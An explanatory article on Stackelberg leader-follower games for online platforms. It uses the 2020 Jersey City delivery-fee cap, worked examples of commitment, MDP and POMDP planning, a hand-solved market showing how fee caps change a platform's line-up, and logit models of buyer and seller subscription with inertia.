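# Stackelberg Games on Regulated Platforms: Planning a Platform's Policy with Buyers and Sellers Built into Its Environment

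## Platforms as leaders: the background

In a Stackelberg game, one player, the leader, commits to an action, and the other players, the followers, observe it before choosing their own. Economists use it to study markets in which one firm sets the terms for everyone else, as online marketplaces do. A food-delivery platform decides what to charge restaurants and diners, and which restaurants to show to each diner. Restaurants and diners then decide whether to sign up, and whether to trade through the platform or around it. Governments sometimes restrict what a powerful platform may charge, and the platform then chooses its terms again within those limits.

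By May 2020 the pandemic had closed dining rooms in Jersey City, New Jersey, and delivery services were taking between 15 and 35 percent of each bill in commission, according to the city's press release *Mayor and Council Partner to Protect already Overburdened Restaurants from Hidden Fees* (2020). On 7 May Mayor Steven Fulop signed an executive order that capped the commission at 10 percent during any state of emergency. Within days, Uber Eats responded by charging customers $3 on every order from a Jersey City restaurant. It also shrank the area to which those restaurants could deliver, according to The Counter's *Cities capped food delivery platform fees during the pandemic*. The timing of the smaller delivery area is less certain than the surcharge, since John Heinis, who covered the dispute for the local news site Hudson County View, describes only an email warning customers that delivery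 distances might shorten.

The order barred delivery services from making up the lost commission by cutting couriers' pay or tips, the trade magazine Restaurant Business reported. It did not stop them from charging customers more, and Uber added a $3 charge to orders from restaurants inside the city. An Uber spokesman said residents would avoid the charge by ordering from neighbouring towns, so a cap meant to protect Jersey City's restaurants gave diners a reason to order elsewhere. Fulop urged people to order directly from the restaurants. One company's reaction in one city cannot show how platforms in general respond to caps, but it illustrates how a platform can adjust to a rule while its customers still have other options.

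### What the leader gains by committing

The standard textbook case of a Stackelberg game has two firms choosing how much to produce. If one firm can fix its quantity before the other moves, it can earn more than if both chose at once. The computer scientists Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm used a smaller game to show where this gain comes from. The leader picks a row and the follower picks a column. The leader's payoff comes first in each cell.

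| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Suppose first that both players choose at the same moment. Top gives the leader one unit more than Bottom whichever column the follower picks, so the leader plays Top. The follower can work this out, and plays Left to get 1 instead of 0. The leader gets 2.

Now suppose the leader commits to Bottom and the follower sees this before choosing. The follower's best response, the choice with the highest payoff for the follower after that commitment, is now Right, so the leader gets 3. Bottom is still the worse row for the leader against either column, and committing to it helps only because it changes which column the follower picks.

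The leader can do better still by committing to odds. Say it plays Top with probability $p$ and Bottom otherwise. The follower then expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so Right is the best response as long as $p$ is below one half. The leader's expected payoff is

$$4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p,$$

which climbs towards 3.5 as $p$ approaches one half. Beyond that point the follower switches to Left, and the leader's payoff drops to $1+p$, never more than 2. The follower pays for the leader's gain here: its own expected payoff falls from 1 to about one half.

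When the leader plays Top exactly half the time, the follower is indifferent, and the outcome depends on how it breaks the tie. A follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour (the optimistic case) plays Right, and the leader gets 3.5. A follower who breaks them against the leader (the pessimistic case) plays Left, and the leader gets only 1.5. Against a pessimistic follower, the leader has no best policy, because it can always do slightly better by moving closer to one half. Playing Top 49 percent of the time yields 3.49, and 49.9 percent yields 3.499. In this game the leader loses almost nothing by stopping just short of the tie, but the optimistic assumption is still a strong one. According to *Computing the Strategy to Commit to in Polymatrix Games*, most of the literature assumes a single follower who breaks ties in the leader's favour, although real followers are unlikely to do so.

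All of this depends on the commitment being real. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies* (2016), Conitzer uses the same game, with every leader payoff one unit lower, to show that the leader must be unable to backtrack and the follower must see the commitment before moving. An announcement alone is not enough. With the payoffs used here, if the leader merely said it would play Bottom and the follower believed it and played Right, the leader would do better by switching to Top and collecting 4. The follower expects this switch and plays Left. If the leader commits to odds, the follower must also know those odds without seeing the draw. If the leader instead tosses its coin in public and then commits to the row that comes up, the follower responds to that row, and the leader can never average more than the 3 it gets from Bottom.

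In a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, the leader chooses a policy that earns it the most, given that the followers will respond to any policy with their own best response, and the followers then play that response. (A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions based on what the player has observed so far.) Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that with one follower, the leader's equilibrium payoffs are at least as high as those it could get when the players move simultaneously. They also found that most of their conclusions fail with three or more players. This matters for platforms, which have thousands of followers. Once the platform has set its terms, each restaurant's best choice depends on what diners and rival restaurants do. The followers are therefore playing a game among themselves, and their response is itself an equilibrium, or one of several.

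### What a platform can set

Jullien, Pavan and Rysman (2021), in *Two-sided Markets, Pricing, and Network Effects*, describe a two-sided market as one where at least two distinct groups interact through an intermediary, the platform, and each group's behaviour directly affects how well the other does. A restaurant that sells its meals to a wholesaler is paid whether or not any diner turns up, but a restaurant listed on a delivery app earns nothing until a diner orders. The restaurant therefore benefits when more diners use the app, and diners benefit when more restaurants do. Economists call this an indirect network effect. More restaurants attract more diners, who attract more restaurants, while a fee that drives off one group makes the platform less valuable to the other.

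This is why the split of the fees can matter as much as their total. Rochet and Tirole (2005), in *Two-Sided Markets*, define a two-sided market by whether the split matters. Suppose the platform charges the buyer $a_B$ and the seller $a_S$ for each transaction. The market is one-sided if the number of transactions depends only on the sum $a_B + a_S$, and two-sided if shifting a dollar from one side to the other changes the number of transactions while the sum stays the same.

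The Jersey City surcharge is a good test of this idea. On a $30 order for which the restaurant had been paying a 20 percent commission, the cap cuts the commission from $6 to $3 and the surcharge adds $3, so the platform's total take is still $6. On a $60 order the surcharge recovers only half of the loss, and on a $12 order it brings in more than the cap took away. Little would change for the restaurant and the diner on the $30 order if the restaurant lowered its menu price by about what it saved in commission, since the diner would then pay roughly the same total. But menu prices do not adjust so smoothly, and Rochet and Tirole list transaction costs among the things that keep the two sides from passing charges on to each other. To the extent that menu prices stay the same, the restaurant keeps more per order and the diner pays more, so the restaurant may well sell fewer meals. The general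 pattern, in which a change that lowers the price on one side tends to raise it on the other, is called the seesaw effect, and Jullien and colleagues review evidence for it from a range of industries.

Rochet and Tirole also separate membership charges from usage charges, and platforms commonly use both. In *Platform Behavior under Market Shocks* (2022), Wang, Ma and colleagues built a simulated marketplace with three fees to study how a platform reacts to a crisis and to regulation. Buyers and sellers each pay a *subscription fee*, a flat charge for being on the platform during one *epoch* (a fee period such as a month). Sellers also pay a *referral rate*, a share of the price of each sale the platform arranges. None of these fees exactly matches a per-order charge on the diner, like the one in Jersey City, but the buyer's subscription fee is the closest.

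A platform can also influence the market through matching, which means choosing the seller to recommend for each query, such as a request for moderately priced sushi. Under the *best-match rule*, it recommends the on-platform seller the buyer likes most. Ma (2026), in the doctoral dissertation *Pricing, Matching, and Bundling*, points out that steering demand to some sellers takes it away from others, who may then leave and stop paying fees. A platform that thinks ahead might therefore send some diners to their second-favourite restaurant to keep that restaurant from leaving. Cutting the delivery radius is a cruder way to control matching, since it limits which restaurants a diner can reach.

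Both kinds of lever are limited by the option of trading elsewhere. A diner who knows a restaurant can phone it or walk in, even while subscribed to the platform. The diner is held back by *off-platform friction*, the cost to a buyer of completing a purchase without the platform. In the simulation of Wang and colleagues, a buyer considers an off-platform purchase only when its value exceeds this friction. A lockdown sharply raises the friction, so a platform can charge higher fees before people leave. Fulop advised people to order direct at a time when this outside option was unusually weak.

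Over a month, a platform's fees meet Conitzer's two requirements, since they are visible and the platform can reasonably hold them fixed. The commitment looks weaker over longer periods. The Counter reported that in June 2020 Grubhub told a San Francisco restaurant owner that the commission on pickup orders would rise from 15 to 22 percent, arguing that the city's cap had expired, and then appeared to back down. Platforms usually keep their matching rules secret, so sellers can respond to a rule only after some experience of the orders it sends them.

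### Planning one month after another

In the two-by-two game the leader moves once, but a platform sets fees every month. This month's fees affect which buyers and sellers are still there next month. The standard tool for such problems is the Markov decision process (MDP), which models a single decision-maker acting over many periods.

Consider a platform with 40 subscribed restaurants, each paying $50 a month, and no other income. The *state* describes the market fully enough that knowing more about the past would not help to predict what comes next. Here it consists of the number of restaurants on the platform and last month's fee. The *action* is the fee for the coming month, and the *reward* is that month's revenue. The *transition function* gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and the action. Suppose that when the fee rises from $50 to $80, each restaurant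 has an even chance of leaving at the end of the first month, and those that stay then stay for good. No restaurant leaves if the fee does not change. The state has to include last month's fee because without it the platform could not tell whether restaurants may leave in the coming month.

Two simple policies are to charge $50 in every month and to charge $80 in every month. The low fee earns $2,000 a month. The high fee earns $3,200 in the first month and then, with 20 restaurants left on average, $1,600 a month. Choosing between them takes a view on how much later money is worth, and *discounting* supplies one. A reward one month away counts for a fraction $\gamma$ of the same reward today, a reward two months away for $\gamma^2$, and so on. Over an endless run of months the policies are worth

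$$\frac{2000}{1-\gamma} \quad\text{and}\quad 3200 + \frac{1600\,\gamma}{1-\gamma}.$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$ the low fee is better, at $20,000 against $17,600. With $\gamma = 0.5$ the high fee is better, at $4,800 against $4,000. The two fees are equally good at $\gamma = 0.75$. A patient platform therefore charges the low fee and keeps its restaurants, while an impatient one in the same market charges the high fee.

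Real platforms do not see the whole state. Wang and colleagues' simulated platform observes who subscribed, what on-platform buyers asked for, and whether they accepted its recommendation, but not which sellers a buyer already knows or who sold what off the platform. In the example, two towns might each have 40 subscribed restaurants and identical order books. Diners in one town know the restaurants' phone numbers, so a restaurant loses little by leaving the app, while diners in the other can find restaurants only through the app. The right fee differs between the towns, and the platform can learn which town it is in only from people's past behavior.

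A problem of this kind is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds to the MDP a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation in each state. Since a single observation no longer gives the platform all the information it needs, its policy may have to depend on the history of its observations. Gerstgrasser, Chakrabarti and colleagues (2026), in *Stackelberg POMDP*, define a policy as a function from an observation history to a distribution over actions.

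### A world that reacts

The even chance of leaving in the example results from 40 restaurant owners each making a decision, but the example treats it as a fixed feature of the environment. An MDP has only one decision-maker, which raises the question of how a platform can plan when thousands of others in its market react to its plans.

One approach is to write down a *follower model*, a rule that turns fees, matching and past experience into the decisions of buyers and sellers, and to make it part of the transition function. The platform is then the only decision-maker left, and the game becomes a planning problem. Wang and colleagues do this with buyers and sellers who compare their likely gains on and off the platform. Gerstgrasser and colleagues do it with followers who learn by trial and error how to respond to the leader. This step is easy to justify if restaurants consider only this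 month's fee and last month's sales, because the state and the action can include both. It is harder to justify if owners also consider what the platform will charge next winter, because that depends on the platform's whole policy, which the platform is still choosing and which the transition function does not take as an input.

The regulator acts as a limit on the leader, the platform. In the planning problem, a *fee cap* removes some of the platform's possible actions, and a tax on part of its revenue changes its reward. A *fee freeze*, an order to keep fees at their earlier level, leaves the platform to choose only its matches. One could also model the regulator as a leader above the platform that searches for the best rule. Wang and colleagues instead specify a set of rules and compare how the platform responds to each.

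Regulators revise their rules in practice. On 26 June 2020, Governor Phil Murphy signed a state law limiting the fees that delivery services charge restaurants during Covid emergencies (New Jersey Governor's Office, *Governor Murphy Signs Legislation to Limit Excessive Third-Party Delivery Service Fees*, 2020). Jersey City later passed an ordinance that caps the delivery fee at 15 percent and restricts platforms from charging extra for menu items, according to the local news site Hoboken Girl (2024). The menu restriction closes off another way for platforms to recover the money they lose to the cap.

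## A two-buyer, two-seller market solved by hand

Before building their full simulation, Wang and colleagues use arithmetic to solve a small market with one platform, two buyers and two sellers. Friction stays as high as in a lockdown, so a single epoch is enough. They use this market to ask whether a platform that maximises its revenue serves buyers and sellers well. The same example can also show what happens when a regulator caps one of the platform's fees.

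Picture the sellers and the queries as points on a line that runs from mild food to spicy. Seller 1 sits at −2 and Seller 2 at 0. Buyer 1 sends 10 queries at −1.9, very close to what Seller 1 cooks, and 10 at −0.9, slightly closer to Seller 2. Buyer 2 sends 20 queries at 1.1. A meal is worth 2 dollars to the buyer, minus the distance between the query and the seller. On the platform, each meal is therefore worth:

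| Queries | Bought from Seller 1 | Bought from Seller 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer 1, 10 at −1.9 | 1.90 | 0.10 |
| Buyer 1, 10 at −0.9 | 0.90 | 1.10 |
| Buyer 2, 20 at 1.1 | −1.10 | 0.90 |

A purchase off the platform also costs the buyer 1 dollar in friction. Buyer 1 knows only Seller 2 and can reach Seller 1 only through the platform. Buyer 2 knows both sellers. Each seller earns 1 dollar per sale, has fixed costs of 10 dollars a month, and shuts down if its sales do not cover those costs.

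In the paper's notation, the three groups of queries sit at $-2+\varepsilon$, $-1+\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$, and contain $m$, $m$ and $2m$ queries. This section uses $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $m = 10$. The numbers are best checked against the proofs in the paper's appendix, because the main text misstates one distance (the first group is $2-\varepsilon$ from Seller 2) and Buyer 2's surplus in two cases.

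Without a platform, Buyer 1 buys the 10 meals worth 1.10 each from Seller 2 and keeps 0.10 per meal after the friction, or 1 dollar in all. Buyer 2 would lose 0.10 on every meal, so it buys none. Seller 2 makes 10 sales and just covers its costs, while Seller 1 makes none and shuts down. *Welfare*, the sum of what buyers, sellers and the platform are left with, is 1 dollar.

### Starting from the last move

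The platform moves first, but to choose its fees it has to know who would join at each possible choice. The solution therefore starts with the followers and ends with the platform, a procedure called *backward induction*. Apt and Simon (2022), in *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information*, illustrate it with the Ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a good in whole percentages, and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. The responder does better by accepting any share above zero, so the proposer keeps 100 percent if the responder would accept an offer of nothing, and 99 percent otherwise. In experiments people often depart from this prediction, which is a reason for caution about any result that leaves a follower with nothing.

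The plain procedure works only when players move one at a time and see every earlier move, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* explains. Here the buyers and sellers see the fees and then decide at the same time without communicating, like the followers in *Stability of ideal Nash equilibrium points in generalized multi-criteria games* (2026). So the last step is to find a *Nash equilibrium* among them, a set of decisions in which no one gains by changing only their own decision.

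We consider each possible set of members in turn. The most a member will pay is their surplus on the platform before fees minus the surplus they would have if they alone left. All members on a side pay the same fee, so the member on that side who is willing to pay least sets it.

### The best-match rule

Suppose first that the platform always recommends the best on-platform seller, and that everyone joins. Seller 1 gets Buyer 1's 10 queries at −1.9, which exactly cover its costs, so the seller fee has to be zero. Buyer 1 gets meals worth 19 + 11 = 30 and would get 1 by leaving, so it would pay up to 29. Buyer 2 gets 20 meals worth 0.90 each and would pay up to 18. The buyer fee is therefore 18, and the platform earns 36.

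If the platform leaves Seller 1 out, all 40 queries go to Seller 2, which has 30 left after its costs and will pay all of it. Buyer 1's meals are then worth only 1 + 11 = 12, so Buyer 1 will pay at most 11, and the buyer fee falls to 11. The platform still earns more, because 11 + 11 + 30 = 52.

| Who joins | Buyer fee | Seller fee | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both buyers, Seller 2 | 11 | 30 | 52 | 60 |
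| Buyer 2, Seller 2 | 18 | 20 | 38 | 39 |
| Buyer 1, Seller 1 | 27 | 10 | 37 | 38 |
| Everyone | 18 | 0 | 36 | 68 |
| Buyer 1, both sellers | 29 | 0 | 29 | 30 |

Wang and colleagues compare the line-ups that earn 52, 37 and 36. The other two line-ups in the table do not change the answer, and any line-up not in the table earns less than 29. The platform therefore chooses the line-up that earns 52, charging buyers 11 and sellers 30, and Seller 1 goes bankrupt. Welfare is 60 dollars, far above the 1 dollar without a platform but 8 dollars less than the market could produce if every query went to its best seller. Seller 1 would have survived only if the seller fee had been zero.

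If the platform raises the buyer fee by one cent from this level, Buyer 1 leaves. Seller 2 then makes 20 sales on the platform and 10 directly to Buyer 1, so it earns 20 after costs, less than the 30 it would have to pay. Seller 2 therefore leaves too, Buyer 2 has no one to buy from, and the platform's revenue drops from 52 to zero.

At the chosen fees, Buyer 1 and Seller 2 are indifferent between joining and staying out, like the responder offered nothing in the Ultimatum game. The platform can make both strictly prefer joining by charging 10.99 and 29.99 instead, which costs it three cents in total. But even at these lower fees there is a second equilibrium in which nobody joins, because a buyer who joined alone would find no sellers and a seller who joined alone would find no buyers.

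Li, Zhang and Zhu (2026), in *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader*, object that the standard formulation lets the leader pick whichever follower equilibrium it likes best, even though the followers may have no reason to play it. They study a leader who plans for the worst equilibrium instead. In this market that leader cannot count on any revenue, because nobody joining is an equilibrium at every pair of fees.

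The figures for the small market therefore assume that the followers settle on the equilibrium that is best for the leader, which makes them optimistic in the sense of *Computing a Pessimistic Leader-Follower Equilibrium with Multiple Followers* (2018). That seems a fair assumption for a platform that already has members, since each one decides whether to leave while the others are still there. It is much less safe for a platform that starts with no members.

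### Sending queries to the weaker seller

Now suppose the platform chooses the matches as well as the fees. It admits everyone and sends $x$ of Buyer 1's queries at −0.9 to Seller 1, although Seller 2 is the better match. After costs, Seller 1 has $x$ dollars left and Seller 2 has $20-x$. There are only 10 such queries, so Seller 1 never has more left than Seller 2, and the platform can charge each seller at most $x$ dollars. Each diverted query therefore raises revenue by 2 dollars, one from each seller.

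Buyer 1 is worse off, since a diverted meal is worth 0.90 instead of 1.10. The platform loses nothing, because Buyer 2 limits the buyer fee to 18, while Buyer 1 would pay up to $29-0.2x$, which is still 27 when all 10 queries are diverted. Diversion only reduces surplus that the platform could not have collected through the fee.

With all 10 queries diverted, the fees are 18 for buyers and 10 for sellers, and revenue is 36 + 20 = 56. Diverting Buyer 2's queries as well would not work, because Buyer 2 places a negative value on Seller 1's food and would decline it. Both sellers stay open, and welfare is 66 rather than 68 because Buyer 1 loses 0.20 dollars on each of 10 meals.

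The platform collects 10 dollars less from sellers and 14 dollars more from buyers than it would by serving Seller 2 alone. Having Seller 1 on the platform makes membership worth enough to Buyer 1 that the platform no longer has to lower the buyer fee to 11 dollars. The plan requires commitment because Seller 1 pays its 10 dollars before seeing any queries.

How much this is worth depends on $\varepsilon$. In general, diverting the queries earns $(6-4\varepsilon)m$ and serving Seller 2 alone earns $(5+2\varepsilon)m$. The difference is

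$$(6-4\varepsilon)m-(5+2\varepsilon)m=(1-6\varepsilon)m,$$

which is positive only when $\varepsilon$ is below 1/6. A larger $\varepsilon$ moves every query towards the spicy end. Buyer 2 then gets less from Seller 2, which lowers the buyer fee when everyone joins. Buyer 1 gets more from Seller 2, which raises the buyer fee when Seller 1 is left out. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$ the platform earns 52 by diverting and 54 by dropping Seller 1, so it drops Seller 1, even though welfare would be 62 with diversion and is 60 without.

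### A platform that cares about its users

The paper's last case returns to the best-match rule, but the platform now maximises its revenue plus $\alpha$ times the surplus of its buyers and sellers, with $\alpha$ below 1. Wang and colleagues offer this as a simple model of regulation, or of a more public-spirited company.

One might expect such a platform to charge everyone a little less. It does not, because a dollar moved from a member to the platform still adds $1-\alpha$ to its objective. For any given line-up it charges the same fees as before. What changes is the line-up. Keeping everyone gives the platform 36 and its users 32, of which Buyer 1 has 12 and Seller 2 has 20. Leaving Seller 1 out gives the platform 52 and its users 8. Keeping everyone is better when

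$$36+32\alpha>52+8\alpha,$$

that is, when $\alpha$ is above two thirds. (The main text of the paper puts the threshold at one half, which is its limit as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero.) Buyers then pay 18 and sellers nothing, and welfare reaches its maximum of 68. Buyer 2 gains nothing from this public spirit and in fact loses the 7 dollars that the lower buyer fee used to leave.

### Capping the seller fee

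The calculation below adds a fee cap to Wang and colleagues' example, which has none, and uses the same numbers and the best-match rule. A regulator sees that the seller fee is 30 and Seller 1 is bankrupt, so it caps the seller fee at 12 and leaves the buyer fee uncapped.

If the platform kept its members and its buyer fee, the cap would move 18 dollars from the platform to Seller 2. Revenue would be 34 and welfare would still be 60. But the platform can earn 37 by serving only Buyer 1 and Seller 1 and charging them 27 and 10. Buyer 2 then buys nothing, Seller 2 shuts down, and welfare falls by 22 dollars to 38. This loss occurs only once the platform resets its fees in response to the cap.

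To find what happens at any other cap $c$, take the line-ups from the table and limit the seller fee to $c$:

- Both buyers and Seller 2 bring in $22+\min(c,30)$.
- Buyer 2 and Seller 2 bring in $18+\min(c,20)$, which is always at least 4 less, so the platform never chooses them.
- Buyer 1 and Seller 1 bring in $27+\min(c,10)$.
- Everyone together brings in 36, since the seller fee is zero anyway.
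- Buyer 1 and both sellers bring in 29, which is always less than 36.

Lowering the seller fee does not change these calculations, because no excluded seller would join at any positive fee. If Seller 1 joined the platform alongside both buyers and Seller 2, it would get 10 queries, which would only just cover its costs and leave nothing for a fee. The same is true of Seller 2 if it joined alongside Buyer 1 and Seller 1.

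The first line-up beats Buyer 1 and Seller 1 when $22+c > 37$, which means the cap is above 15. Buyer 1 and Seller 1 beat the full line-up when $27+c > 36$, which means the cap is above 9.

| Cap on the seller fee | Who joins | Buyer fee | Seller fee | Revenue | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 or more | Both buyers, Seller 2 | 11 | 30 | 52 | 60 |
| 15 to 30 | Both buyers, Seller 2 | 11 | $c$ | $22+c$ | 60 |
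| 10 to 15 | Buyer 1, Seller 1 | 27 | 10 | 37 | 38 |
| 9 to 10 | Buyer 1, Seller 1 | 27 | $c$ | $27+c$ | 38 |
| Below 9 | Everyone | 18 | 0 | 36 | 68 |

At exactly 15 and exactly 9 the platform is indifferent between the two neighbouring rows.

A mild cap of 20 lets Seller 2 keep 10 dollars more, as the cap's supporters would hope, but does nothing for Seller 1. Tightening the cap to 12 saves Seller 1 but bankrupts Seller 2, and the buyer fee more than doubles. A cap of 8 gives the best outcome the market can produce. A regulator who tried only one of these levels would draw the wrong conclusion about the others, and one who predicted the effects from the platform's present members and fees would be wrong at both 12 and 8. In the paper's larger, many-period market, a cap on the referral rate alone also leads the platform to raise its other fees.

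But the good result at caps below 9 is fragile, because it requires Seller 1 to join when it would only break even. The platform cannot attract Seller 1 with a lower fee, because the fee is already zero. If Seller 1 stays out when it would only break even, the platform's best line-up is again Buyer 1 and Seller 1 with a positive seller fee, and welfare is 38 at every positive cap below 15.

The harmful range also depends on the best-match rule. If the platform may choose its matches, it already prefers to charge sellers 10 and divert Buyer 1's queries, so a cap of 10 or more changes nothing. Under a lower cap $c$, it still keeps everyone, charges sellers the full $c$, and earns $36+2c$ while needing to divert only $c$ queries. With a cap of 5, it earns 46, and welfare is 67 if it diverts no more than necessary. Ma similarly concludes from simulations that a platform can use matching to sustain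 its revenue and support smaller sellers when commissions are regulated.

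## How buyers and sellers choose

With two buyers, two sellers and a single month, one can check every combination of subscribers by hand. The full simulation by Wang and colleagues has ten buyers and ten sellers, which allows more than a million combinations in each of its twelve epochs. They give each buyer and seller a fixed rule instead of searching these combinations for an equilibrium. Buyers use their rule for every purchase, and both sides use theirs once an epoch to decide whether to subscribe.

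### One purchase

The full model places food on a square instead of the line from mild to spicy used in the hand-solved market. One coordinate is the kind of food and the other is its price level, both from 0 to 1. Every buyer and seller has a fixed position on the square. Each buyer sends ten of the 100 queries in an epoch, and these scatter around the buyer's position, since someone who usually wants moderately priced sushi will sometimes want something else.

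If a query $q$ is a distance $d$ from seller $s$, the meal is worth

$$u(q,s)=e^{-2d}$$

to the buyer. A perfect match is worth 1, a seller 0.1 away is worth 0.82, and a seller 0.2 away is worth 0.67.

Each buyer knows some of the sellers from the start and can order from them directly. If the buyer has subscribed, the platform also suggests a seller for each query. The buyer then compares the surplus from ordering directly with the surplus from the platform:

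$$u^w=\max\{u(q,s_w)-\mu,\;0\},\qquad u^p=u(q,s_p).$$

Here $s_w$ is the best seller the buyer knows and can still afford, $\mu$ is the off-platform friction, and $s_p$ is the seller the platform suggests. The platform surplus $u^p$ is zero if the buyer has not subscribed or if the suggested seller is too expensive for the buyer's remaining budget. The buyer takes the better option, and buys nothing if both are worth zero. If the platform suggests the seller the buyer would have chosen off the platform, the buyer orders through the platform and avoids the friction.

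Suppose a buyer knows a restaurant at distance 0.1 that has not subscribed, and the platform's best suggestion is at distance 0.2. In normal times the friction is 0.1, so the buyer gets 0.72 from ordering directly and 0.67 from using the platform, and orders directly. If the friction rises above 0.15, the buyer switches to the platform. At a friction of 0.9, a direct order is worth nothing, and a buyer without a subscription orders nothing.

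A buyer's budget for an epoch is the buyer's price level times the number of queries. A buyer at price level 0.4 therefore has 4 to spend on ten queries. Eight meals at 0.5 each use up that budget, so the last two queries end without a purchase.

Apart from the budget, price matters only as a coordinate. It is not subtracted from the buyer's surplus, so a meal priced below what the buyer wanted is as poor a match as one priced the same amount above. Sellers' coordinates are fixed, so a restaurant cannot raise its menu prices to recover a fee, as a real one can.

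### What sellers earn, and when they close

A seller with price $v$ spends a share $\omega$ of it on making the meal, between 20 and 40 percent. With a referral rate $P_R$, its profit per sale is

$$v(1-\omega-P_R)\ \text{on the platform},\qquad v(1-\omega)\ \text{off it}.$$

At a referral rate of 0.1, a seller with a price of 0.5 and a cost share of 0.3 earns 0.30 on a platform sale and 0.35 on a direct one. If the subscription fee is 2, the seller needs seven platform sales to cover it. A seller with the same cost share but a price of 0.2 earns only 0.12 per platform sale and needs seventeen, in a market with 100 total queries.

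Sellers cannot decline an order. A seller with a cost share of 0.3 loses money on every platform sale when the referral rate is above 0.7, and can do nothing about it until its next chance to leave.

Under the shutdown rule, which Ma states most clearly, a seller closes permanently after a set number of consecutive epochs without positive surplus. In the simulations that number is two, and closed sellers are not replaced. Unlike the hand-solved market, the full model has no fixed costs, so a seller off the platform can survive on one sale every other month. A subscribed seller can close despite making a dozen sales a month if those sales do not cover its fees.

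### Whether to subscribe

At the start of each epoch, the platform announces its fees, and everyone sees the current friction. Each buyer and seller then reconsiders their choice with some probability and otherwise keeps it.

A buyer who wakes estimates what the coming epoch would be worth with and without a subscription, by replaying last epoch's queries under the new friction $\mu'$ and the new buyer fee $P_B$:

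$$\xi^w=\sum_t u^w_t(\mu'),\qquad \xi^p=-P_B+\sum_t\max\{u^w_t(\mu'),\,u^p_t\}.$$

The sums run over the buyer's queries. The buyer assumes that everyone else will do what they did last epoch. A buyer who was already subscribed can use the platform's actual suggestions. An unsubscribed buyer received none, so Wang and colleagues assume the platform honestly shows which sellers it would have recommended, perhaps through a trial period.

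A seller makes the same comparison by counting sales:

$$\xi^w=n'\,v(1-\omega),\qquad \xi^p=-P_S+n^p\,v(1-\omega-P_R)+n^w\,v(1-\omega).$$

Here $P_S$ is the seller fee, $n^p$ and $n^w$ are the platform and direct sales the seller expects if it subscribes, and $n'$ is the number of direct sales it expects if it doesn't. To find $n'$, the seller must know which rival the platform would suggest in its place and which buyers would then still prefer to order from it directly. A real restaurant would have to guess at both, but a seller in the model knows them exactly.

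The model then adds *inertia*, a bonus for sticking with the present choice. Its size is the logarithm of the number of epochs in a row for which the buyer or seller has made that choice. Switching resets the count to one, and since the logarithm of one is zero, someone who has just switched has no attachment to the new choice. Writing $\sigma^p$ and $\sigma^w$ for the bonus on and off the platform, one of which is always zero, the probability of subscribing is

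$$\Pr(\text{subscribe})=\frac{e^{\xi^p+\sigma^p}}{e^{\xi^p+\sigma^p}+e^{\xi^w+\sigma^w}}.$$

This is a *logit* rule: the better option is more likely, but never certain.

If a buyer has an estimated surplus of 3 on the platform and 2 off it, raising the buyer fee by 1 makes the two options equally good. The last column of the table shows what happens after this increase.

| Buyer's recent history | Surplus 3 on, 2 off | After a fee rise of 1 |
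|---|---|---|
| No inertia | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Four epochs on the platform | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| Four epochs off the platform | 0.40 | 0.20 |

Because inertia enters the logit as a logarithm, making the same choice for $n$ epochs multiplies the odds of keeping it by $n$. A buyer who has stayed away for four epochs needs a gain of $\log 4$, about 1.39, before joining becomes as likely as not. After twelve epochs the required gain is about 2.48. The fee rise therefore drives away fewer long-standing members than new ones, but former members become harder to win back each month.

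Ma draws each participant's starting inertia from the whole numbers −2 to 2, with positive numbers for those who start on the platform. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the formula gives no usable bonus for a participant who starts at zero.

### The grounds for inertia and logit choice

Economists commonly use the logit rule for choices between a few options. It follows from assuming that each option has some extra value the model leaves out, such as a diner's dislike of apps, and that this value varies randomly with a Gumbel distribution. The rule makes demand change smoothly with fees. In the hand-solved market, raising the buyer fee by one cent cut the platform's revenue from 52 to zero. Under the logit rule, a fee rise of 0.01 lowers the first probability in the table from 0.731 to 0.729.

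However, the smoothness of demand depends on the units used to measure surplus. The formula has no separate parameter for the amount of randomness, so without inertia, a gain worth one perfectly matched meal per epoch gives a 73 percent chance of joining. If the same meal counted as 10 units, the chance would be almost 100 percent, and an inertia bonus of $\log 4$ would hardly matter. The strength of both randomness and inertia therefore depends on the chosen scale, and evidence that people behave roughly this way does not establish what that scale should be.

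Wang and colleagues cite studies of inertia in packaged groceries, health insurance and car insurance. They also cite work by Oblander and McCarthy on restaurant delivery, the closest to their subject, which found that delivery habits formed during the pandemic outlasted the shock. Repeated choices alone are weak evidence of inertia, because a household that orders through an app for a year may just like the app. The model avoids counting that preference twice only if the estimated surplus already captures it.

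The cited research is also mostly about consumers, but the model applies the same bonus to sellers. A restaurant may be less prone to habit than a diner because it sees its monthly accounts, or more prone if leaving means retraining staff. Wang and colleagues cite earlier economic models to support the additive form of the bonus. They base the logarithm on the intuition that people become less likely to switch the longer they have stayed with an option.

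### Several outcomes at the same fees

In the hand-solved market, nobody joining was an equilibrium at every pair of fees. Weyl (2009), in *A Price Theory of Multi-Sided Platforms*, gives a minimal example of the same problem. Suppose diners and restaurants each value the platform at the share of the other group that joins, and every member pays a fee of one half. Everyone joining is an equilibrium because each member gains one half, and nobody joining is also an equilibrium because anyone who joined alone would lose one half. The fees alone therefore do not determine how many people join.

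Weyl calls this the "chicken and egg" problem. In *Chicken & Egg*, Caillaud and Jullien (2003) studied competing intermediaries with such network effects and found that the market can settle into efficient structures or some inefficient ones. Jullien and colleagues write that multiple equilibria are common in platform models, and suggest that economists may need new equilibrium concepts to pick out the relevant ones.

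Weyl's own answer is an *insulating tariff*, a fee on one side that adjusts to how many people join on the other. In the example, the platform could charge each diner the share of restaurants that join, minus 0.1. A diner then gains 0.1 whatever the restaurants do, so all the diners join. Knowing this, the restaurants join too, and each diner pays 0.9. The platform would owe each diner 0.1 if no restaurants joined, but it never has to pay because that promise attracts the diners, who attract the restaurants.

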